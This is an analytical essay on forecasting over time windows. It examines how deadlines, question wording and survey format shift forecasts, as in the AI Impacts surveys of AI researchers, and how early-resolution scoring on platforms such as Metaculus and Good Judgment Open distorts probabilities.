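Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly more accurate about which countries would acquire them. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did so within 25 years, compared with 52% from the other forecasters, and they gave lower probabilities than the others to the countries that didn't. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues add that the nuclear specialists reasoned better about how risk accumulates, since their answers came closest to the constant-hazard figures. That claim has weaker support, because in the paper's regression, which covered both subjects, specialists were not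 significantly closer to those figures than other forecasters (p = 0.31).

### A century of nuclear risk

The 1997 group also judged the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. These judgments allow a more direct comparison because they concern the same event and each longer period includes the shorter ones.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
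|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists' average | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Constant hazard from their 10-year figure | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Other forecasters' average | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant hazard from their 10-year figure | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The specialists and non-specialists gave about the same probability for a century, but the non-specialists put far too much of it into the first decade. Only the specialists appear to have understood how risk accumulates.

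However, most of the non-specialists' apparent error comes from averaging their answers. Their ten-year answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points. A person who gives 50% for ten years has little room to go higher, so applying a constant hazard to each person's answer and then averaging gives much less than 75% for 100 years. If the answers followed a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling a spread of probabilities, the averages should have been about 25% for 25 years, 36% for 50 years and 47% for 100 years. The non-specialists' actual averages were only five to seven points lower. The same correction lowers the figure expected from the specialists for 100 years to 34%, so their answers rose slightly too fast, if anything.

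With only 11 specialists and 23 others, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. Comparing a group's average forecasts with a constant hazard requires this correction first, because otherwise ordinary disagreement among forecasters will look like insensitivity to time.

### Could the risk really fall?

A forecaster accused of ignoring the length of the window can reply that the danger is greatest at the start, but Tetlock and colleagues reject this defence for their own forecasters. They accept that the risk of border changes may sometimes rise or fall over time, but say that it did not do so in 1997–2022.

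The outcomes in their study suggest otherwise. Of the 40 possible border changes, four happened in the first five years, one in the next five and four in the last fifteen. The hazard was therefore about 2.1% a year in the first period, 0.6% in the second and 0.8% in the third. The nuclear questions show a similar drop after the first decade. Across the lists from both years, one of the 42 forecast events happened within five years, three more within ten and only one after that.

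Some of the decline comes from the choice of questions. The researchers picked disputes that attentive newspaper readers in 1997 could imagine getting worse, and the most dangerous of these were likely to reach a crisis early. A forecaster who knew which disputes those were should have given them high five-year probabilities. One who couldn't tell them apart could reasonably let the probabilities level off, for the same reason that Emil's estimate falls as quiet years pass. The pattern could also be luck, because there were so few events and several of them involved Ethiopia or Russia.

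Levelling off did not make the nuclear forecasters less accurate. Their average 25-year forecasts were already about five points too high, and a steeper rise from the same starting point would have made them worse. Tetlock and colleagues recognise that errors can cancel like this, so a forecaster who starts too high may benefit from adjusting too little. A good accuracy score at 25 years is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has properly taken the length of the window into account.

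The defence is much less convincing for the Assad experiment. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups of ordinary forecasters should have held similar views about Syria. Nothing about the war suggested that the danger would disappear after three months.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning people to windows of one, two, three, six and twelve months. If forecasters expected a crisis that would soon pass, their answers would rise steeply across the shorter windows and then level off. If they were ignoring the window, they would answer about 40% at every length. Researchers could also return to the three-month group after a quiet three months and ask about the following three. People who believed that the danger was concentrated at the start should now say about 2%, while people who were judging how unstable the regime felt would probably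 say about 40% again.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to show people several windows at once and remind them that the probability cannot fall as the window grows. Tetlock's forecasters in 1988 and 1997 had both kinds of help and did far better than the ordinary forecasters in the Assad experiment. But all of Tetlock's forecasters received the reminder, so there is no comparison group to show how much it helped. The Assad experiment also used different questions and participants.

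Training may also make people pay more attention to deadlines. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on experiments with a course that taught tournament forecasters about common biases and about politics. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improved overall accuracy by 8–12%, and selecting superforecasters by 25–40%, but note that both estimates come mainly from short-range questions. The estimates don't show whether the course made people pay more attention to deadlines. In another of the 2015 seminars, Tetlock said that finding out which parts of the training worked would take a larger and more expensive tournament, and that until then he had only hunches.

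The cause of the superforecasters' better answers is equally unclear. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters were more intelligent and open-minded than the average forecaster, revised their forecasts more often and worked in livelier teams. Selection may also explain part of the result. Every tournament question had a deadline, so people who ignored deadlines would have tended to score badly and miss the top 2%.

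Tetlock and colleagues recommend that future studies ask separately whether an event will happen and when, as the LEAP survey did for AGI. They propose this format mainly to avoid the rounding problem, but it also keeps people from ignoring time, since they have to estimate it directly. The format may introduce its own distortions, because people can give quite different forecasts when asked for a year instead of a probability.

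A forecaster can also consider the windows one at a time. For Assad, the forecaster would ask how likely he is to fall in the first three months and then, if he survives, how likely he is to fall in the next three. Someone who answers 40% both times is committed to 64% for the six months. Someone who expects the danger to pass can answer 40% and then 2%, but will have to explain the drop. The second question should assume that Assad has survived the first three months, so that the answers cannot imply a total above 100%. Tetlock mentions in his seminars that this can happen when people think in detailed scenarios.

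This method works only if people pay attention to the length of each piece. Someone who says 40% for a window of any length will reach 64% with two three-month pieces, 78% with three two-month pieces and 95% with six one-month pieces.

Starting from a base rate avoids this problem because the rate is stated per unit of time. Tetlock's training encourages forecasters to look for comparable cases. If one in ten comparable regimes falls each year, the starting point is about 2.6% for three months and 5.1% for six. The desertions and the fighting in the capital would then be reasons to raise both figures.

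## Asking for a probability or asking for a year

A question about timing can name a deadline and ask for a probability, as the questions about Assad did, or name a probability and ask for a year. In surveys of AI researchers, this choice has made a large difference, though it shouldn't matter. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Researchers asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of this 34 years away, while those asked for years put it 17 years away.

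### Two ways to read one curve

In a fixed-years question, forecasters are given a year t and estimate F(t), the probability that the event will have happened by then. In a fixed-probabilities question, they are given a probability p and estimate the year t at which F(t) = p. Both answers give a point on the same cumulative curve F.

The invented forecaster answered fixed-years questions by giving the breakthrough a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of happening within one, three and eight years. If asked instead how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, the forecaster should answer one year, about six years and about 20 years. The last figure assumes that the hazard stays at 11.2% a year after 2034. Answering "three years" for 50% would contradict the 30% already given for that deadline.

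The two forms collect slightly different information. Fixed-years answers give no information about dates after the last one listed. Fixed-probabilities answers can extend much further ahead, but some people have no date to give for some of the probabilities. If a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the breakthrough will never come, the curve levels off at 75%, so there is no year by which the breakthrough is 90% likely.

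In a survey, each person usually gets only one form, so researchers have to compare the medians of different groups. Suppose the median answer to "when will it be 50% likely?" is 20 years. Half of that group answered 20 years or less, so half would give a probability of at least 50% for a deadline 20 years away. The median answer to the fixed-years question about that deadline should therefore also be 50%. If researchers assign the forms at random, a gap much larger than sampling error means that the form changed people's answers.

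### How AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts has published results from three surveys of researchers whose work had appeared at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says almost all of the questions were identical across the three. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and promised the results soon in the *FAQ* on its methods. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, repeated this on 30 July 2025 in a forum thread, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The results do not appear to have been published since.

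In each survey, a random half of the respondents got fixed-years questions throughout and the other half got fixed-probabilities questions. The questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used asked one half how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked the other half how likely such machines were in 10, 20 and 40 years. For most other milestones, the last deadline was 50 years away. (The 40 was originally a typing error, which AI Impacts kept so that the surveys would stay comparable.)

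Everyone therefore gave three points on a curve. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged all the curves, combining answers to both forms of the question. The average curve reached 50% in 2047, which became the survey's best-known result.

Before fitting, the researchers removed answers that broke the ordering rule. In 2023 these were 555 of 17,793 answers, from 206 people. Some respondents had apparently misread the fixed-years question and divided 100% among the periods between deadlines. The researchers therefore removed another 117 answers that added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

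### The size of the gap

The 2016 medians come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and the 2023 medians come from Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The table shows every-task and job milestones for which the median answer to the question asking for a year matches a deadline in the question asking for a probability, so no interpolation is necessary. The two percentages in each row should be equal.

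| Survey and milestone | Years ahead | Fixed-probabilities form | Fixed-years form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 2016, truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| 2016, retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| 2016, surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 2016, surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| 2016, AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 2016, every occupation | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| 2016, every task | 40 | 50% | 30% |
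| 2023, every task | 20 | 50% | 30% |

(For an occupation, the milestone is that machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people.)

The fixed-years form gives a lower probability, which means a later arrival, in every row except one, where the two forms match. For every task in 2023, the median respondent reached a 10% chance after 5 years in the fixed-probabilities form and 10 years in the fixed-years form, and a 50% chance after 20 and 40 years respectively.

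The form of the question shifts the whole distribution of answers, not just the median. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 answers about retail salespeople, about 85% of the people given the fixed-probabilities form put the 50% date within 20 years. Among those given the fixed-years form, the median probability for 20 years was only 50%.

In 2016 the effect was less certain, because the sample was small. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) ran a regression on each person's 50% date for every task, allowing for region, gender, seniority and citations. The result implies that the fixed-probabilities form shortened the expected wait by about 29%, with a 95% range from 1% to 49%. Place of study had a larger effect, as people who had studied in North America expected a wait nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

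The same gap appeared when AI Impacts tried its questions on paid online volunteers, so it isn't peculiar to AI researchers. Grace and colleagues also cite earlier forecasting research outside AI that found differences between the two forms but gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know which is more accurate either, so they give both forms equal weight.

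The surveys are poorly suited to deciding between the two forms by checking old answers against events. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years, and an AI proof of one appeared in 2026. When AI advances faster than respondents expected, the form that produces earlier dates will look more accurate on most milestones at once, whatever caused the gap. If progress had been slow, the fixed-years form would have looked more accurate for an equally poor reason. A fair test would need many unrelated events, some earlier than expected and some later.

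### What could cause it

Several habits could make the two forms disagree, and each would bend the curves in a different way.

| Habit | Effect on the fixed-years curve | Effect on the fixed-probabilities curve |
|---|---|---|
| Paying too little attention to the number in the question | Too flat: too high early, too low late | Too steep: the three dates are too close together |
| Treating the listed years as a typical range | Pulled towards 50% at the middle deadline | None |
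| Treating the listed probabilities as a sign that the event is likely | None | Too high, especially late |
| Rounding | Small probabilities become zero | Dates move a little in either direction |
| Reluctance to name distant dates | None | Too early, especially for distant milestones |
| Giving the probability of each period instead of the total so far | Too low after the first deadline | None |

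If people paid too little attention to the number in the question, as they did in the Assad experiment, the curves would cross, and the fixed-years form would give the higher probability at short deadlines. The 2016 and 2023 medians show no such reversal, even for surgeons ten years ahead. People given the fixed-years form in 2023 also clearly responded strongly to the deadline. Their medians for every task were 10%, 30% and 50% at 10, 20 and 40 years, whereas a constant hazard starting from the same 10% would give 10%, 19% and 34%. A rising hazard is reasonable for a technology under development, so this doesn't prove that they adjusted by the right amount.

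In both groups, the wait for a 50% chance was also four times the wait for a 10% chance. Inattention would have made this ratio larger for one form of the question and smaller for the other. It may still explain part of the pattern for truck drivers, where the two forms agreed at 50% but differed by 15 percentage points at 20 years.

In the fixed-years form, the median probabilities that AI research would be automated within 10, 20 and 50 years were 0%, 1% and 10%, far below what answers to the form asking for a year implied. If people had taken the listed years as a typical range, the fixed-years form would have led to earlier forecasts for distant milestones. Someone who expected automating AI research to take a century would have seen those deadlines and raised their probabilities.

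The listed probabilities are a more promising explanation. Asking when something will be 90% likely suggests that it will become 90% likely at some point. Anyone who doubts this has to write "never", and hardly anyone did. The surveyors recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 90% chance of every task was about 457,000 years. Even if "never" answers alone produced that mean, only about four of the 875 people gave them. The median expert in the LEAP survey, which used a less demanding definition of AGI, left a 20% chance that it would come after 2100 or never. That is some reason to doubt that almost all the others were sure such machines would come eventually.

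Rounding can explain only small differences. A respondent who thinks the chance is 3% may write 0%, and one whose 50% date is 23 years away may write 20 or 25. Neither error is large enough to explain the difference between 90% and 60% for retail salespeople.

Reluctance to name distant dates would explain why the forms gave the same date for a 50% chance of truck drivers being replaceable, 10 years away, but widely different dates for AI researchers, whose 50% date was 50 years away in the fixed-probabilities form. People did not simply refuse to name distant dates, since the median 90% date for every occupation in 2016 was 200 years away, but they may still have shortened long waits. In 2023 the median dates for every occupation were 40, 70 and 100 years away. If one person had given those answers, the hazard would be about 0.3% a year for the first 40 years and 5.4% a year for the last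 30. That could reflect a sincere belief that progress will accelerate, or a tendency to treat a century as the furthest sensible answer.

Finally, some people with the fixed-years form may have given the probability for each period separately. The invented forecaster would then answer 10%, 20% and 30% instead of 10%, 30% and 60%. These answers rise and don't add up to 100%, so the survey's filters would keep them, and the fitted curve would be too late. This mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't change the answer for the first deadline, ten years, where the median for surgeons already differed by a factor of two.

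Which form to trust depends on why their answers differ. If people shorten distant waits or take the 90% as a hint, the fixed-probabilities dates are too early and the fixed-years answers deserve more weight. If people misread the deadlines as separate periods, the fixed-probabilities dates deserve more weight. The surveys suggest a mixture of causes, with problems in the fixed-probabilities form accounting for most of the difference, but they were not designed to separate these effects.

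Simple experiments could do so. Surveyors could randomly vary the probabilities they list, asking some people about 10%, 30% and 50% instead of 10%, 50% and 90%. If the 90% acts as a hint, dropping it should make the 50% date later. They could also add deadlines of 100 and 200 years to the fixed-years form to see whether respondents expect the probability to rise as steeply as the other form implies. Or they could give people both forms, point out any contradiction and ask which answer they want to change.

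### "Live to" and "die by"

Another way to test consistency is to keep the deadline and reverse the event. A 60% chance of living to 85 is a 40% chance of dying before then, so it shouldn't matter which one a survey asks about. In studies of life expectancy, however, answers tend to imply longer lives when people are asked about their chance of living to a certain age than when they are asked about their chance of dying by it.

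One plausible explanation is that each question brings to mind reasons for the outcome it names. "Live to" may make people think of healthy habits and medical progress, while "die by" may make them think of illnesses in the family. This cannot by itself explain the gap in the AI surveys, because there both forms of the question name the technology's arrival.

The reversed question would still be useful for AI. Surveyors could ask how likely it is that machines will still not outperform humans at every task in 20 years. A group whose median is 30% for arrival should give a median of 70%. If people tend to give low probabilities to anything that sounds dramatic, the reversed question might avoid that effect and bring the fixed-years answers closer to the fixed-probabilities ones. If they lean towards whichever outcome the question names, it would make arrival look even later.

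### From three answers to a headline year

Respondents to the 2023 survey did not see the curve that the researchers later fitted to their answers. Adamczewski reanalysed the data to find out how much the published dates depended on the fitting and averaging.

The original analysis fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This distribution described Emil's uncertainty about a hazard rate earlier, but here it describes the arrival time itself. Two numbers determine its shape, so it can pass through two of a person's three points but usually not all three. The fitting method minimised squared differences between probabilities, which treats a change from 94% to 99% like one from 50% to 55%. As a result, it sometimes matched two answers almost exactly and fitted the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which means odds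 several hundred times higher.

Adamczewski tried a fitting method that penalises such errors more heavily, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Many individual curves changed noticeably, but the average curve barely moved. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he does not fully understand why the poor ones had so little effect.

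That result is reassuring about the curves he compared, but the three answers can still fit very different forecasts. For every occupation, the median fixed-years answers in 2023 were 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years. Suppose one person gave both. If the hazard from then on stayed at its average between those two deadlines, this person's 50% date would be about 257 years away. If the cumulative hazard kept growing as the same power of time, the date would be about 142 years away. The two answers don't favour either assumption. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the belief that the event may never happen.

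To combine the curves, the original analysis took the mean probability for each year. Adamczewski prefers the median, which gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He has little confidence that this is an improvement, but the alternatives had worse problems. Averaging the years fails because a few answers of "never" outweigh all the others. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasting researchers recommend, fails because a single answer of 0% can reduce the combined probability to zero.

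For the years 2080 and 2100, answers about every occupation form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so the mean falls between the two groups. The median is usually below the mean for early dates and above it for late ones, so its curve is steeper. I think the mean is easier to defend for using the survey as a forecast, because it keeps the disagreement as uncertainty, which the median discards.

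The choice of method matters most away from the middle of the curve. With the mean, the probability for every occupation reaches 80% only in 2843, because a minority of respondents give probabilities close to zero for centuries. The 50% dates hardly depend on the method, as the figures for every task show.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers on every task | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Published: both forms, gamma curves, mean | 2047 |
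| Both forms, flexible curves, median | Close to 2047 |
| Fixed-probabilities answers only, gamma curves, mean | 2040 |
| Fixed-years answers only, gamma curves, mean | 2057 |

The form of the question therefore changes the headline year by up to 17 years, much more than the statistical choices do. A confidence interval around the average doesn't include this uncertainty, because it describes only how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. Asking more researchers the same questions wouldn't remove the gap between the forms.

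Adamczewski recommends publishing at least two points on the curve, along with the range of opinion. His combined curve, which also includes the answers about occupations, gives 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. A reader who sees only one median year would miss this disagreement, which is far larger than any effect of the question's form.

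### Every task and every occupation

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answers even more than asking for years instead of probabilities. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their answers were decades later in all three surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
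|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, but the surveyors assigned the questions at random, as in the Assad experiment.

The wording affects answers within each form. The table shows how far ahead the median respondent in 2023 placed a 10% chance.

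| Form of the question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 5 years | 40 years |
| Fixed-years | 10 years | 50 years |

Changing the form of the question makes the forecast wait 2 times as long for tasks and 1.25 times as long for occupations. Changing "task" to "occupation" has a larger effect, making the wait 8 times as long in one form and 5 times as long in the other.

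Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they point out several differences between the questions. One is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This is unlikely to account for much of the gap. In the fixed-years form, the median probability at 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. To explain that whole difference, respondents would have had to expect disruption to prevent about fourteen out of fifteen cases in which the milestone would otherwise have been reached.

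Some respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks. Others may have thought about when employers would replace people, although the question told them to consider only whether machines could do the work. Either reading would make the occupations date later even if the respondent's beliefs were consistent.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before answering about every occupation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. In 2016 the median date for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years away for the job they named and 90 years away for all occupations. People seem to have based their answer for all occupations on the hardest job they had just imagined. Respondents who were asked about every task had no such prompt.

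Other answers suggest that people forget hard cases when nobody mentions them. In 2016, respondents expected machines to do every task in 40 years but to do an AI researcher's job in 50. In 2023, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 24 years but took 27 years to reach the same chance for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which is itself a task. People asked about "every task" seem to imagine a vaguer and easier goal than its definition describes. Surveyors could test this by asking about a few difficult tasks first. The later dates aren't necessarily right, because people can overestimate the difficulty of a particular job, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 showed.

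Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He proposes treating the two questions as versions of the same question and giving them equal weight, which puts the 50% date at 2073.

Combining the answers makes it harder to quote only the more convenient result, but the combined date, 2073, needs to be interpreted as carefully as the separate ones. If the two questions describe the same event, 2073 is a compromise between answers that cannot both be right. If some respondents took the question about occupations to be about workers actually being replaced, the combined curve mixes forecasts of two different events, and its midpoint is not a forecast of either.

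## How scoring and early resolution distort deadline forecasts

The surveys of AI researchers offered no reward for accuracy, but forecasting platforms give points, rankings and sometimes money, usually as soon as the outcome is known. If the question is about an unscheduled event, forecasters who expected it get their reward as soon as it happens, while those who doubted it have to wait until the deadline passes without it.

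*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a forecaster who admitted to responding to this incentive. The forecaster, who ranked in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, was predicting whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. They commented that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" was probably five years away and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". A forecaster who doesn't care about points awarded that late will do better by entering a higher probability than they believe.

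### The best report for an impatient forecaster

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper. Hoga and Lehmann show that this guarantee fails when forecasters value early scores more than late ones and the date of the score depends on the outcome.

They use the best-of-three contest mentioned earlier. Alice has won the first match against Bob, so she can win the series in the second match or the third, while Bob can win it only in the third. Let p be the probability that Alice wins the series, p₂ the probability that she wins it in the second match, and r the extra value the forecaster places on a score that comes one match sooner. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's best report is

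(p + p₂r) / (1 + p₂r).

If the players are evenly matched, Alice has a 50% chance of winning in the second match and a 25% chance of winning in the third, so her total chance of winning, p, is 75%. A forecaster who values a score received after the second match 20% more than one received after the third should report 77.3%. The report equals p only if the forecaster values both scores equally or Alice cannot win in the second match.

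If the same forecaster were asked about Bob instead, they should report 22.7% rather than 25%. The two distorted reports still add up to 100%, so comparing them would not reveal the distortion.

Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for a forecaster who submits a whole cumulative curve. The score in this case is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). At every date, it takes the squared gap between the curve and the outcome, which is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, and it adds these up over all dates. If the forecaster discounts the future at a rate r, the best curve to report is

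G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)],

where E means the expected value, and T equals the final deadline if the event comes later or never. In effect, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each arrival date by the value of a reward on that date, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The reported curve is never below the honest one.

The table applies this to the invented forecaster, assuming that the hazard is constant between deadlines and that the forecaster receives a score when the breakthrough happens, or at the end of 2034 if it hasn't happened by then.

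| Deadline | Honest forecast | Best report, discounting at 5% a year | Best report, discounting at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| End of 2029 | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| End of 2034 | 60% | 66% | 71% |

The distorted curves rise with the deadline, so they also pass the ordering check. As the discount rate grows without limit, the best report moves all the probability to the earliest date on which the event could happen.

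### The Metaculus test

Researchers can't observe what forecasters believe, so Hoga and Lehmann looked for the distortion in calibration, which compares forecast probabilities with how often the events happen. Metaculus awards points soon after an outcome is known. If impatience for those points affects forecasts, they should be too high for unscheduled events that, if they happen, must happen early, but not for scheduled events.

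The sample, which ended in August 2024, contained 2,005 yes-or-no questions, all classified by hand. Of these, 775 concerned scheduled events, and 798 concerned events that could happen early but could be ruled out only at the deadline. Another 197 concerned events that could be ruled out early but confirmed only at the deadline, and 235 were ambiguous. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the scheduled events happened, but only 17.1% of the unscheduled ones did.

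This could be due to the subjects of the questions or to the people who chose to answer them. Elections account for 25% of the forecasts on scheduled events and less than 3% of those on unscheduled ones. To make the two sets similar in subject, Hoga and Lehmann gave extra weight to forecasts on topics that were rare for their type of question. They also compared each forecaster only with themselves, using the 202 people who had made at least 80 forecasts of each type, spread over at least 40 events. Neither step changed the gap much.

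The table shows the forecasts at which events happened with a given frequency, according to the fitted lines.

| Share of events that happened | Forecast, scheduled events | Forecast, unscheduled events |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% |

Scheduled events with a forecast of 70% happened about 70% of the time, but unscheduled events happened that often when the forecast was 79%. The exact figure in the bottom right corner is 100.4%, which is impossible and shows that a straight line fits badly at the top. But the miscalibration is real, because no more than 90% of the unscheduled events happened at any forecast level. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that removing the extra miscalibration would have improved accuracy on unscheduled events by at least 3.5%.

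The result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) implies. The 202 forecasters answered many of the same questions, so they do not provide 202 independent tests. For example, 10% of the forecasts on unscheduled events involve Russia, compared with 1% of those on scheduled events. If the war in Ukraine happened to take fewer dramatic turns than it could have, nearly all the forecasters would have given probabilities that were too high, for the same reason.

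### Impatience or slow updating?

Hoga and Lehmann accept that a cognitive bias specific to unscheduled events could produce the same gap. They argue against this explanation using the 197 questions about events that could be ruled out early, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. A team can be knocked out in any round but can win only in the final, so an impatient forecaster should give too low a probability. Forecasts on these questions were too low on average, though the pattern was less clear and most of the questions were about sport. Hoga and Lehmann find it implausible that a cognitive bias would make forecasts too high when an event can happen early and too low when it can be ruled out early.

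But slow updating would also produce errors that reverse when the question is reversed. Someone who doesn't adjust for the passing of time will give too high a probability that an event will happen by a deadline, and too low a probability that it won't. They will also underestimate a team that is still in the tournament after three rounds. A tendency to overestimate dramatic change would produce the same reversal, since anyone who overestimates the chance of war underestimates the chance of peace. Reversing the questions therefore cannot distinguish impatience from these other explanations.

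The timing of the forecasts is more informative. Hoga and Lehmann repeated the analysis using only each person's first forecast on a question, then only their last. Impatience should matter more for first forecasts because more time remains until the deadline, while slow updating should matter more for last forecasts because more time has passed. At a frequency of 70%, their estimates imply a gap between unscheduled and scheduled events of about 8 points for first forecasts and 5.5 for last forecasts.

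This is only weak evidence for impatience over slow updating. Hoga and Lehmann did not test whether the difference between first and last forecasts could be chance, and a person who forecasts only once appears in both sets. The data also record forecasts only when people submit them, so a forecast that someone entered and forgot isn't counted again as it goes out of date. Slow updating could affect a first forecast only indirectly, for example if newcomers copied a crowd forecast that was itself out of date. Sempere and Lawsen think a new user could reach the Metaculus top 100 within a few months by entering the crowd's median on every question.

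Impatience doesn't explain the size of the gap as easily. To report 79% while believing 70%, a forecaster has to value the score for an early "yes" about 1.6 times as much as the score for a "no" at the deadline. The average forecast in the sample covered a period of 227 days. If the event happens halfway through that period, the forecaster gets the points less than four months sooner. Someone that impatient would value one point now as much as four points a year from now. The gap at 30% requires a ratio of only about 1.2, and simple discounting doesn't explain why the two ratios differ so much.

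There is also evidence that people underreact to the passage of time when no forecasting score is involved. In *No News Is News*, Giglio and Shue (2014) studied share prices after companies announced mergers. The hazard of completion varies over the year after the announcement, and this variation strongly predicted returns, which suggests that investors had not fully priced it in. The sample covered more than 5,000 mergers from 1970 to 2010, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #16* (2018).

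I think Hoga and Lehmann have good evidence that Metaculus forecasts on unscheduled events were too high, but much weaker evidence that impatience was the reason. An experiment could settle the cause by randomly assigning forecasters to receive their scores either when the event happens or always at the deadline. If both groups' forecasts were too high by the same amount, impatience would not be the cause. An easier first step would be to compare ordinary Metaculus questions with those in tournaments that pay prizes on a fixed date, where Hoga and Lehmann expect a weaker effect.

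They expect the distortion to be larger for long-term questions, such as those about future technology. Most long-term questions on Metaculus were still open in 2024, so the data cannot confirm this.

### A rule that rewarded high early forecasts

Even a perfectly patient forecaster can have a reason to exaggerate if a platform averages scores only over the days a question is open. Sempere and Lawsen found this problem on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that calculated a Brier score for each day and averaged them this way. If a question planned for a year closed after two weeks because the event had happened, the forecasts from those two weeks determined the whole score. If the event never happened, they counted for only 2/52 of it.

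In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the first two weeks and cannot happen after that. A forecaster who reports x for the first two weeks and zero from then on has an expected penalty of

0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x².

The expected penalty is smallest, at 0.026, when the forecaster reports 74%. Reporting the honest 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.081, more than three times as large.

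The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. Sempere and Lawsen say that a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question should report 99.86%. They seem to have entered 1 instead of 0.01 in their formula. With 0.01, it gives about 88%, which is still far too high for an event with a 1% chance.

Sempere and Lawsen give the real example of a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister before 23 April 2021. The consensus began at about 66%, with 182 days to go. Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days, so Laplace's rule, treating each day as a trial, gives only about 7%. Large protests against his government at the time made a figure well above 7% reasonable, but Sempere and Lawsen consider the early forecasts too high. Under a constant hazard, the forecast would have fallen from 66% to 42%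 by the halfway point, but the consensus followed a very different path.

Prayut stayed in office past the deadline. One question cannot show that the scoring rule was responsible, especially since slow updating and overreaction to the protests could also have kept the consensus too high. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters exaggerated on purpose. They suggest that people may have learned which habits improved their scores, or that those who already had such habits rose in the rankings.

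The flaw also affects research that relied on these scores. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem during the US intelligence tournaments, but that other participants voted against correcting it. The winning team in those tournaments had moved its combined forecasts away from 50%. In an example Sempere and Lawsen built, where the event has a 25% chance of happening each day, this adjustment improved the score under the flawed rule (from 0.193 to 0.182, where lower is better) but worsened it under a correct one (from 0.154 to 0.160). They think the flaw could account for an advantage of 10–20% at most. Good Judgment reported that its superforecasters beat other teams by 35–72%, so most of that lead would remain. The superforecasters' own platform uses a proper scoring rule.

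Dividing by the planned length of the question instead of its actual length fixes this. In the two-week example, the early forecasts then count for 2/52 of the score whatever happens, and the best forecast to report is 10%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same method: if a question resolves early, each day from then until the scheduled close gets a score of zero. Without this, according to Metaculus, people could exploit a question about a new Moon landing before 2030 by predicting nearly 100% at first and lowering their forecast later.

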